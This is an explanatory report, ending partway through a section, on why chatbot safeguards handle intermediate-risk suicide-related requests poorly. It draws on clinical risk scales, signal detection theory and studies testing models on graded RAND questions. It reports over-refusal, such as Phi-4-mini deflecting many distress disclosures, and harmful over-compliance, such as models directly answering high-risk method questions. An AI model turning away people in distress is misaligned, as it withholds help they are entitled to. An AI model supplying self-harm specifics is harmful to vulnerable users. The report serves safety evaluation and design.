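# Why language model safeguards fail on intermediate-risk requests, and what clinical risk stratification shows

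## What intermediate-risk requests are, and how models and clinics sort risk

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse some requests. This training works best when a request is plainly harmless or plainly dangerous. Many requests fall between the two on a scale of possible harm. These intermediate-risk requests come up in medicine, chemistry and computer security, and in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The evidence is fullest for suicide, because clinicians have sorted people into bands of low, medium and high suicide risk for decades. Suicide risk also involves many chatbot users. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) cites an OpenAI count of over 1.2 million users a week whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

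Five messages, in rising order of concern, show the range:

1. Someone asks how many people die by suicide in a country each year.
2. Someone asks which warning signs to look for in a friend who has become withdrawn.
3. Someone asks for guidance for a person having suicidal thoughts, and does not say who the person is.
4. Someone who has mentioned a bad few weeks asks how dangerous a certain thing is, and gives no reason for asking.
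5. Someone says they intend to end their life and asks for help in doing it.

HealthDay reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation sorted 30 test questions into five levels of this kind. Euronews (2025) gives a request like step 3 as an example of their medium level.

Requests at the two ends of the ladder are easy to judge. Withholding a national statistic makes nobody safer, and hardly anyone would argue that a model should help with an attempt. Step 4 is much harder because the person asking may be a parent clearing out a cupboard, a nurse, a crime writer or someone in danger. The parent has a real use for the answer, perhaps an urgent one, but the person in danger could be harmed by it. Researchers call this a dual-use request because the answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and the intent is unclear.

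At step 3, few people would want a refusal, but a worried sister needs a different reply from a person who is indirectly describing their own thoughts. Whoever replies has to decide how much information to give, how much to listen and when to refer the person for help. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, concluded from its testing of Claude that a general-purpose assistant cannot reliably strike that balance.

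A clinician would consider the person's history. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) identify previous suicide attempts and self-harm as the strongest predictors of suicide, and note that most AI systems have no access to that history. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledged in December 2025 that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the appropriate response "is not always clear-cut". Its single-message tests cover clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous messages. Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly concerning messages and refused 0.075% of the benign ones, but Anthropic published no figure for the ambiguous ones.

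### Three things that "risk" can mean

Sorting risk is difficult partly because people use the word "risk" for three different things: the danger to the person writing, the harm that the requested information could do, and the harm in the reply itself. One can be high while another is low. A person close to a suicide attempt may ask only for help with a letter to a landlord. A toxicology student in no danger may ask for facts that would be dangerous for someone else to have. A reply that contains no dangerous facts can still leave a desperate person feeling dismissed.

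Researchers do not always keep these quantities separate. Krishnan and colleagues contrast a Korean collection of posts, which experts graded by how harmful the content was, with scales that grade the risk to the person who wrote the post. Both are called suicide content detection, but a score on one cannot replace a score on the other. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) uses a more careful design, with 90 simulated conversations in which each artificial user was assigned a risk level (none, low, high or immediate) and, separately, a degree of openness about it. A psychologist and two counsellors or therapists then rated how the chatbot handled each conversation. A chatbot can therefore be rated well with a user at immediate risk and badly with a user at no risk.

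Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, also measure the harm in the reply, separately from whether the model refused. Their checklist has 29 yes-or-no items under five headings: inattention, bias and stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical affirmation, and a kind of overconfidence they call epistemic arrogance.

The distinction between a disclosure and a request for instructions matters most when both contain the same alarming words. In a disclosure, someone describes their own distress or suicidal thoughts; in a request for instructions, someone asks for the means to act. The model should withhold the instructions but keep engaging with someone who makes a disclosure. Goel and colleagues argue that when one message contains both, the model can firmly refuse the instructions and still respond to the distress.

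OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the written rules for ChatGPT, takes a similar approach. It bars the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and also from changing the subject or quitting when a user discusses their mental health. In one example, a user describes a personal calamity and then asks an ordinary shopping question. The compliant reply responds to the user's situation and leaves the question unanswered. Presumably, the model should answer the same question if the user hasn't described a calamity.

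### The layers of a safeguard

The first layer of a chatbot's safeguards is the model's trained behaviour. Developers shape this behaviour by rewarding the answers they want and, in many products, by adding standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A model that can only answer in full or refuse has a refuse-or-comply design. A model that can also give a partial answer, or decline one thing while offering support, has something closer to a graded response policy, which has three or more responses matched to the level of risk.

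A second layer is the moderation classifier, a separate model that scores text for policy violations. OpenAI offers developers one with three categories for self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, content in which the speaker expresses an intention to do it, and content that encourages it or gives instructions. The intention category concerns the danger to the writer, while the instructions category mostly concerns the information in the text. Scores run from 0 to 1 and express the classifier's confidence that a text belongs in a category. A message that scores 0.9 is more likely to be about self-harm than one that scores 0.5, but its author is not necessarily in greater danger. OpenAI's documentation advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns against using them to block content automatically.

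The third layer consists of product features. On Claude's consumer site, a classifier scans conversations and can trigger a banner with crisis helplines. Anthropic's protocol for suicidal ideation also covers users who want to help someone else and fiction that centres on suicide, so the banner doesn't necessarily mean the user is at risk. Anthropic's help pages also describe a short digital safety plan that users draw up to get through bad moments. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, trained staff review the conversation and may send that person a brief alert, without any of the chat.

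These layers can act independently. A model may answer a question in full while a banner appears above the answer, so the product's response is graded even if the model's is not. Testing the model alone misses this, but it is hard to tell from a test of the whole product which layer produced the graded response.

### How clinics sort risk

Risk stratification means sorting people into ordered bands of risk so that each band gets its own response. It requires a risk scale, which is a set of questions or observations that yields a score, and cut-offs, which are the scores where one band ends and the next begins. Each band also needs an action, because a label has little purpose if it doesn't change a person's care.

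The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a standard example. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, three American universities developed it for a 2007 study of treatments for adolescents with depression, and hospitals, schools, prisons and armed forces now use it. The person asking the questions needs no mental health training.

The short screener has six questions at most. Everyone is asked the first two, on whether they have wished to be dead and whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves in the past month. Those who answer yes to the second are asked three more, on whether they have thought about how they would do it, had some intention of acting, or worked out a plan. Everyone is then asked the sixth, on whether they have ever done or prepared to do anything to end their life, and whether this was in the past three months.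 The full scale also rates the intensity of the thoughts, including their frequency, duration and controllability, according to a study from Nairobi (*Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*).

The scale's publisher, the Columbia Lighthouse Project, leaves users much of the decision about how to sort answers into risk bands. It singles out the most worrisome answers (recent intention, a recent plan, or any suicidal behaviour in the past three months) and suggests its cut-offs as anchors for high, moderate and low risk, but it tells organisations to adapt the actions to their own resources. Two versions for emergency departments show how much discretion this gives users. One is the project's current form, *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), and the other is a three-band version in FPnotebook, an online reference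 for family doctors.

| Answer | 2026 emergency form | Three-band version in FPnotebook |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to be dead, or thoughts of suicide | Mental health referral at discharge | Low: mental health referral at discharge |
| Has thought about how | Mental health referral at discharge | Moderate: consider a mental health consultation during the visit, with safety precautions |
| Some intention, or a plan | Immediate notice to a physician or mental health staff, with safety precautions | High: notify the medical provider |
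| Suicidal behaviour more than three months ago | Mental health referral at discharge | Moderate: as above |
| Suicidal behaviour within three months | Immediate notice, with safety precautions | High: as above |

The three-band version has a middle band, but the 2026 form no longer does. In the three-band version, someone who has thought about how to attempt suicide but has no intention of acting may see a specialist before leaving. Under the 2026 form, that person gets the same referral as someone with a passive wish to be dead. The questions still rise in five steps, but they lead to only two actions. The Columbia Lighthouse Project's primary-care form (2026) groups the answers in the same way but attaches milder actions. A developer who hopes to copy how clinics treat the middle band will therefore find more than one approach.

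Krishnan and colleagues do distinguish the middle levels of risk. They adapted the Columbia scale to single online posts, and a psychiatrist among them matched each of four levels to a response. A post that mentions suicide with no personal sign of risk calls for little more than pointing to available resources. Passive thoughts of death call for direct engagement, a safety plan and follow-up. Once the person posting is considering methods or has access to means, the standard of care is prompt evaluation and help putting the means out of reach. A recent or imminent attempt is an emergency. They argue that a system with a single flag has to either treat every disclosure as an emergency or give them all the same, less intensive response.

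Clinicians have another advantage in the middle band because they can ask the patient directly, and the Columbia questions are deliberately blunt. Developers differ on whether a model should do the same. In its rules on illicit requests, OpenAI forbids the model to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse, and has it assume good intentions when the intent is unclear. The behaviours Anthropic checks for in longer conversations about self-harm include asking clarifying questions.

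Four terms describe how well a nurse or a classifier sorts cases by risk. Sensitivity is the share of truly risky cases that the method flags. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it leaves alone. The base rate is how common risky cases are. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky. It depends heavily on the base rate, because when the feared event is rare, even a good method flags mostly people to whom it will not happen. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If so, the "high risk" label has a positive predictive value of 3 or 4%, though this is one expert's rule of thumb and only a rough guide.

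Clinicians also speak of under-triage, assigning a case less urgency than it needs, and over-triage, assigning it more. Both happen partly because a person can approach a crisis and step back from it within one conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, for this reason, some in the field doubt that anyone should assign risk labels at all.

### What it means for a safeguard to fail

One way a model can fail is by giving an answer it should withhold. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how ChatGPT can point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its filters had let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the severity.

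A model also fails when it withholds help it should give. Refusing a request that was safe to answer is over-refusal, and turning away from a disclosure is arguably worse. Goel and colleagues gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, without further guidance. The small model Phi-4-mini refused, deflected or failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the collection, while most of the other models hardly ever did.

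Safeguards may also treat similar cases differently. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports how often newer models answered the 30 RAND questions directly, meaning they gave the information asked for. On the five questions that clinicians had rated high-risk, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 3 Flash never gave a direct answer. GPT-5 gave one 33.6% of the time, GPT-5.1 78.8% and GPT-5.2 56.2%. A user's chance of a direct answer therefore depended on the company and the release. These rates cannot all be right, but the figures do not show which one is.

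Lastly, a model can engage badly. Judd and Vaz (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of risk, the reverse of good clinical practice.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. In one condition, Goel and colleagues told the models which suicide-related themes a Reddit post contained. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one item flagged on the checklist rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. If the study had counted only refusals, the change would have looked like pure improvement. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

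## What detection and decision theory predict about the middle of a risk scale

Signal detection theory describes how an observer makes a yes-or-no decision from unreliable evidence. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise. Psychologists then used it to study perception, and David Green and John Swets wrote the classic textbook in 1966. The observer can be a radiologist, a nurse with a questionnaire, a moderation classifier or a language model deciding whether to refuse. Each case has a true severity, but the observer sees only that severity plus random error, or noise. The observer answers yes to every case that looks more severe than a cut-off and no to the rest.

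*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the idea with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes have pressures between 10 and 50, so a reading from 10 to 40 could come from either. A doctor who puts the cut-off anywhere in that range will alarm some healthy patients or miss some sick ones, and usually both. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

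Their illustrative figures for mammography show how many more false alarms come with finding more cancers. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those numbers to 95 and 50.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. A very strict cut-off gives a point near the bottom left, where the observer almost never says yes, and a very lenient one gives a point near the top right. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the better the evidence, the more the curve bulges towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is the chance that the observer, shown one true case and one non-case, picks out the true one. It runs from 0.5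 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy.

Two numbers summarise an observer. The first, written d′, measures how well the observer tells the two kinds of case apart, and the second, c, measures how reluctant the observer is to say yes:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.6. For the radiologist, d′ barely changes, from 1.7 at the stricter cut-off to 1.6 at the more lenient one, while c falls from 0 to −0.8. She is more willing to raise the alarm but no better at recognising cancer.

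A single accuracy score hides this difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether language models call an outside tool at the right times. Two small models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost identical balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. A developer would need to make Gemma call the tool more often and Phi less often.

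### Moving the cut-off and improving the evidence

Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error at once. Swets and colleagues describe a study on predicting how far prostate cancer had spread. Age alone gave an area under the curve of 0.58. Adding a blood test raised it to 0.74, a biopsy grade to 0.81, and MRI features to 0.86. The scan was especially useful for patients whose blood and biopsy results were intermediate and inconclusive, raising the share of advanced cancers caught from 29% to 47% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

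In mammography, too, the benefit was concentrated in hard cases. When radiologists used a checklist of image features and a computed probability of cancer, the area under the ROC curve rose by only 0.02 across all cases, but from 0.60 to 0.72 on the difficult ones. This matters for chatbots because most of them lack a user's history of suicide attempts, and adjusting the cut-off doesn't make up for that missing information.

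Observers can also use very different cut-offs without anyone noticing. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases to test how well its technicians detected cracks. Nobody had told the technicians what cut-off to use. Swets and colleagues report that false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, which means some technicians reported cracks in nearly every sound specimen.

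Instructions to a language model seem to change its cut-off for refusing more than its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of standing instruction, such as to refuse, to answer or to clarify. With refusal counted as the "yes" response, the average c was 0.30 under instructions to refuse and 0.55 under instructions to answer, and all 13 models had a lower c when told to refuse. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, roughly the average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

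More detailed instructions did not help the models discriminate either. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared vague instructions, explicit instructions, and explicit instructions with a default for doubtful cases. The models refused more at each step, but their discrimination (d′) stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. There is less evidence for the strongest models, because the three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests each in this analysis, while the ten open models answered 850.

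Dong and colleagues added a fixed direction to the internal activations of several open models, which made the models more likely to say yes, and then trained each model to imitate its altered version. This moved the cut-off without significantly changing the ability to discriminate. By contrast, training on correct answers moved the cut-off and also improved discrimination. Two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had cut-offs on opposite sides of the neutral point, so size alone does not determine a model's cut-off.

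Models differ in more than their cut-offs. If they differed only in cut-offs, the models that refuse the most harmless requests would comply with the fewest harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two rates. Gupta and Tanwisuth likewise found large differences in d′ between models. A developer choosing between two models may therefore find one that is better on both counts, but a developer who only rewrites a model's instructions should mostly expect to reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

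### Five levels and three tasks

The predictions for the middle of a scale depend on the observer's task. Suppose requests come in five levels of severity, one unit apart, and the noise in the observer's readings has a standard deviation of 0.6 units. About two-thirds of readings then fall within 0.6 units of the true level. The table gives the results for three tasks.

| True level | Names the level correctly | Refuses, with the cut-off at 3 | Two runs disagree on refusing | Names the level correctly after pulling estimates halfway to the centre |
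|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 5% | 9% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 95% | 9% | 45% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

When asked to name the level of a request, the observer picks the one nearest to the reading. The observer errs only when the noise exceeds half a unit, which happens 20% of the time in each direction. Nothing lies below level 1, so the observer can misread a level 1 request only upwards and gets it right 80% of the time. A level 3 request can be misread in both directions, which leaves 60%. The evidence is equally good at every level, and the gap comes entirely from the end levels having only one neighbour. We should therefore expect lower scores on middle levels by default in any labelling test, and only a larger gap than this would show that an observer has special trouble with the middle.

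Psychologists call this pattern the bow effect and have studied it for decades. In absolute identification experiments, people hear tones or see lines that differ in only one respect, and label each with its place in the order. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews many such experiments. People label the smallest and largest items best, and the dip in accuracy in the middle deepens as the number of items grows. Correcting for the restricted room for error at the ends greatly reduces the bow, as expected from the arithmetic above, but doesn't remove it. In some experiments, people were also worse at telling neighbouring items apart in the middle of the range, which a constant amount of noise can't explain.

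The review also reports that roughly doubling the spacing between tones hardly changed performance. If noise were constant, the simple theory predicts that doubling the distance between levels would raise accuracy in the middle from 60% to 90%. The noise seems to grow with the range that people have to cover, which is one reason to doubt that more sharply worded definitions of "low", "medium" and "high" would fix the middle band. Stewart and colleagues also list limits on how much information people can convey in such tasks, equivalent to perfectly labelling about three levels of saltiness and at most about five of pitch. These limits may not apply to suicide risk, which isn't a single sensation and which clinicians judge from many cues, but they give some reason to doubt scales with many fine bands.

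Researchers disagree about what causes the rest of the bow. Stewart and colleagues argue that people judge each item against the one before it, and show that labels drift towards the previous item. *Autocorrelation in category judgement* attributes the bow to responses varying more in the middle of the set.

**Refusing above a cut-off.** Now the observer can only comply or refuse, and refuses whenever the reading exceeds 3. The refusal rate rises from almost 0% at the lowest risk level to almost 100% at the highest, and is 50% at level 3. Two runs on the same level 3 request disagree half the time, compared with 9% of the time at levels 2 and 4. A refuse-or-comply design can therefore look erratic in the middle of the scale and dependable at both ends, even if it judges risk equally well at every level.

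Disagreement occurs near the cut-off, which need not be at the level that researchers call borderline. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and tested four models on them. Gondil reports that the models refused 0.3% of the "borderline" requests at level 3 and 57% of the "likely harmful" requests at level 4. A cut-off at about 3.9, with noise of 0.34 units, would produce those two figures. The models in effect treated level 3 as safe, so testing only that level would have revealed hardly any inconsistency.

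Noise can also take two forms. If the error varies from run to run, the same request will get different answers. A model may instead misread a particular request the same way every time, in which case each request gets a steady answer but similar requests get different ones. Gondil tested each request in three wordings, and with three trials a refusal rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. This design nearly guarantees the finding that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, from which Gondil concluded that true ambiguity is rare. The number of requests for which a change of wording changed the outcome is more informative: 75 of 300 with GPT-5.2, 32 to 38 with the two Claude models, and 18 with Llama 3.1 405B.

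A benchmark of only clear cases cannot show where the cut-off is. In the example, observers with cut-offs at 2.5 and 3.5 would both be right more than 99% of the time on levels 1 and 5, but the first would refuse 80% of level 3 requests and the second 20%. Anthropic's good results for Claude on clearly concerning and clearly benign messages are compatible with either cut-off. A small shift in the cut-off can also greatly change the responses to requests near it. A shift of 1.2 standard deviations of the noise would be enough to explain the jump in direct answers to the high-risk RAND questions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, although the figures can't rule out that the newer model also read the questions differently.

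Some raters avoid extremes and pull their estimates towards the centre of the scale. Suppose that a rater moves every case halfway towards level 3, so that a level 5 case registers as a 4 and a level 1 case as a 2, and that the noise of 0.6 is added afterwards. Accuracy is now highest in the middle, at 60%, and falls to 20% at the ends, where the rater under-triages four out of five emergencies and over-triages four out of five trivial cases. If the noise comes before the pull, the pull shrinks it too, and the contrast is sharper, with accuracy of about 5, 50, 90, 50 and 5% across the five levels. The next section describes a triage experiment whose results show this pattern.

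Someone who expects most cases to be moderate can make smaller errors on average by pulling extreme readings toward the middle. But the errors are larger for the few people who really are at an extreme, and they are the people suicide prevention most needs to identify.

The naming task and the pull towards the centre give opposite predictions, so a claim that observers are "worse in the middle" means little unless it specifies the task. *Absolute Memory for Tempo in Musicians and Non-Musicians* reports that, of the tempos participants had learned, they were worst at identifying the central one, 101 beats per minute, but best at producing it.

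All three examples also assume that the observer can tell how severe a case is, which language models may not do well. Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about whether it would be wise to use a tool in a given physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored each question from −3 to +3 for how much the tool would help. The share of yes answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, whereas it would have risen steadily with the score if the models had weighed the evidence by degrees. No model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1, and the typical model said yes to only about 50% of questions scored 0 or higher.

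Models may not treat danger as they treat humidifiers. If they do, a refusal rate near 50% would not mean that a request is of moderate severity, and a model's answers would not contain the distinctions needed to sort requests into five bands.

### When the risky case is rare

The best cut-off depends on the base rate. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be very good. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign requests, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. If 1 request in 10 were harmful, about 91% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

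Swets and colleagues describe a real case of HIV screening at a company where about 3 in 1,000 employees had the virus. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive confirmatory test still had only a 13% chance of being infected, so about six in seven such employees would have received a false diagnosis. The section on follow-up studies covers the predictive values that suicide scales have reached in practice.

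There is a formula for the best cut-off. Swets and colleagues express the cut-off as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier a given reading is to come from a risky case than from a safe one. The observer should say yes when that ratio exceeds

(share of safe cases ÷ share of risky cases) × (what is at stake in a safe case ÷ what is at stake in a risky case).

The stakes of a case are the benefit of getting it right plus the harm of getting it wrong. If 1 case in 1,000 is risky and the stakes are equal for risky and safe cases, the evidence has to favour danger by 999 to 1 before flagging is worthwhile. If a risky case matters a thousand times as much as a safe one, the required ratio drops to about 1. A developer who cannot put a figure on the stakes can still estimate how they compare for risky and safe cases, and the formula uses only that ratio.

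The formula also implies that one cut-off can't suit every population. Swets and colleagues note that estimated HIV rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With the stakes held constant, the best ratio falls from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. Yet the tests kept the cut-offs that manufacturers had first set for screening donated blood. The users of a public chatbot and those of a crisis service's chatbot differ in much the same way, so a developer who copies a cut-off from one to the other makes the same mistake.

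### When a third response pays

So far the observer has had two responses. Now add limited help, which might mean general safety information without the dangerous specifics. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, and count the right response as costing nothing. Complying with a harmful request costs H and refusing a benign one costs B. Limited help costs a if the request is benign, because the person gets less than they needed, and b if it is harmful, because even partial help may do some damage. The average costs are:

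- comply: pH
- refuse: (1 − p)B
- limited help: (1 − p)a + pb

Limited help is better than complying when (1 − p)a + pb < pH, which simplifies to p > a/(a + H − b). Limited help is better than refusing when (1 − p)a + pb < (1 − p)B, which simplifies to p < (B − a)/(B − a + b). Between those two probabilities, limited help has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose complying with a harmful request causes a loss of H = 10, refusing a harmless one causes a loss of B = 2, and limited help causes a loss of a = 0.5 if the request is harmless and b = 1.5 if it is harmful. Limited help then has the lowest expected loss for every probability of harm from 5.6% to 50%. Without that option, the best choice switches from complying to refusing at B/(B + H), or 16.7%. Complying and refusing both have an expected loss of 1.67 at that point, and limited help reduces it to 0.67, the largest reduction at any probability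 of harm.

A third response isn't always useful. If limited help is poorly designed, with a = 1.5 and b = 5, it beats complying only at probabilities above 23% and beats refusing only at probabilities below 9%. No probability meets both conditions, so either refusing or complying is better than limited help at every probability. In general, a middle band exists only when a/B + b/H is less than 1. The sum is 0.4 in the first example and 1.25 in the second.

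This condition means that limited help is worth having when it does better than some random mixture of refusing and complying. A model that tosses a coin between the two incurs half of B when the request is benign and half of H when it is harmful, so the two fractions add up to exactly 1, as they do for any other random mixture. A vague answer that frustrates the parent clearing out a cupboard and still gives useful detail to someone in danger may well fail this test.

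In the base-rate example, a request flagged by the classifier has an 8% chance of being harmful. With the first set of costs, that is too low to justify refusal if the model can only answer in full or refuse, so it should answer in full despite the flag. If the model can also give limited help, 8% falls inside the band for that response, and the flag becomes useful.

The middle band can fall near the bottom of the probability scale. If the possible harm is ten times as bad, with H = 100 and b = 15, limited help is best when the probability of harm is between 0.6% and 9%, and refusal is best above 9%. A request can call for caution because harm is fairly likely or because the harm, though unlikely, would be very serious. A scale that labels both "medium" loses the information needed to choose a response.

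Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two threshold probabilities of disease for deciding whether to treat a patient. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and in between order a test and act on the result. Swets and colleagues describe a similar practice in law school admissions. Barring surprises, schools admit applicants with high index scores and reject those with low ones, while a committee reads the files in between more closely.

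Unlike limited help, the doctor's middle response gathers evidence. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a clarifying question. Suppose a question causes a loss of 0.1 through delay and annoyance, exposes 70% of harmful requests, and wrongly casts suspicion on 5% of benign ones. If H = 10, B = 2, and the chatbot can only refuse or comply afterwards, asking first is best when the probability of harm is between about 3% and 37%. If people with harmful aims mostly lie, so that the question exposes only 20% of them, the range shrinks to between about 10% and 18%. This gives some support to OpenAI's rule against interrogating users about illicit requests. It's a weaker argument against asking someone in distress how they are, since that person has less to gain from a false answer.

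Mungan (2026), in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, corrects the original derivation, which treats a test as simply positive or negative. Many tests give a score, and the best cut-off on that score shifts with the patient's prior risk. Ignoring this shift makes testing look less worthwhile than it is. Moderation classifiers also give scores, so reducing a score to a yes or no too early would understate the value of the system's middle band in the same way.

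Computer scientists reached the same structure separately. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits C. K. Chow's 1970 work with the cost-based version of the "reject option", which lets a classifier abstain when it is unsure. (Here "reject" means to decline to classify a case, not to refuse a user's request.) In the simplest version, every error costs 1 and abstaining costs a fixed amount d. Under the formulas above, the classifier should then abstain when p lies between d and 1 − d, a range that exists only if d is less than 1/2. Yao, in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, describes a later framework with the options to accept, reject or defer, and also computes its two thresholds from costs.

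These rules all depend on good estimates of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class of case. The models Gondil tested differ in how far their confidence can be trusted, though their task was to predict their own refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating for 85% of requests, and those predictions were right 98.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B was right only 76.3% of the time at the same rating. A developer could reasonably send Sonnet's less confident cases to a human reviewer, but the same policy with Llama would let many mistakes through.

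### Why disclosures change the sums

The calculation so far assumes that refusing a harmful request has no downside. That may be close to true when a stranger wants to hurt someone else, but it is wrong when users disclose that they are at risk themselves, because the model then turns away the person who might be harmed. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which proposes refusals based on psychological theory, argues that a single boundary between complying and refusing misses the chance to give users real support.

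If p is the probability that the writer is at risk and R is the cost of refusing a writer who is, the average cost of refusing becomes (1 − p)B + pR. The lower threshold for limited help does not change, because it depends only on the costs of limited help and complying. The upper threshold becomes (B − a)/(B − a + b − R) if R is less than b. With the first set of costs and R = 1, the upper threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

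Once R exceeds b, which is 1.5 in this example, the upper threshold disappears. Refusing a person at risk then does more damage than a limited, supportive reply, so refusal never has the lowest expected harm, however high the risk. The model can still withhold every dangerous detail, which helps keep b low, but under these assumptions it should not end the conversation.

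## Experiments that give models cases of graded risk

Much of the evidence that language models mishandle the middle of a risk scale comes from the 30 RAND questions about suicide. McBain, Cantor and colleagues published the first results in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025). Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of chatbots and suicide in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* (2026), and judged the McBain study the most methodologically robust evidence on how chatbots assess risk.

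The questions ask for statistics or policy facts, information about suicide methods and access to them, or advice about suicidal thoughts. Thirteen clinicians scored each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers then sorted the questions into five levels by average score (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). The levels therefore grade the harm that the information could do, not the danger to the person asking. A message in which someone discloses suicidal thoughts and asks for advice was rated medium risk, as were questions about how to buy things that people use in suicide attempts.

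In October 2024 the researchers put each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that they used cloud services for developers, so the consumer apps' extra safeguards did not apply. Two team members coded all 9,000 responses as direct or not direct.

None of the models directly answered any very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the very-low-risk ones, while Gemini did so 25% of the time. At the high level, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT answered low-risk questions directly slightly less often (73%) than high-risk ones, and it often avoided direct answers to people looking for support. The odds of a direct response to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ significantly from the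 odds for very-low-risk questions.

That last result is weaker than it seems because each level has only four to ten questions. Asking a question 100 times gives a precise rate for that question but doesn't increase the number of questions. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, later ran the same questions on five newer models. They estimated that the odds of a direct response were 3.6 times as high for low-risk questions as for very-low-risk ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 170. With so few questions, a study could easily miss a large difference between two levels.

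The differences between chatbots were much clearer. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.37), and Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's.

### The same questions on newer models

*Beyond Simulations* repeated the test on six newer general-purpose models and on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Each model answered each question 100 times, and GPT-4o judged whether the responses were direct. The table gives the percentage of direct responses at each level.

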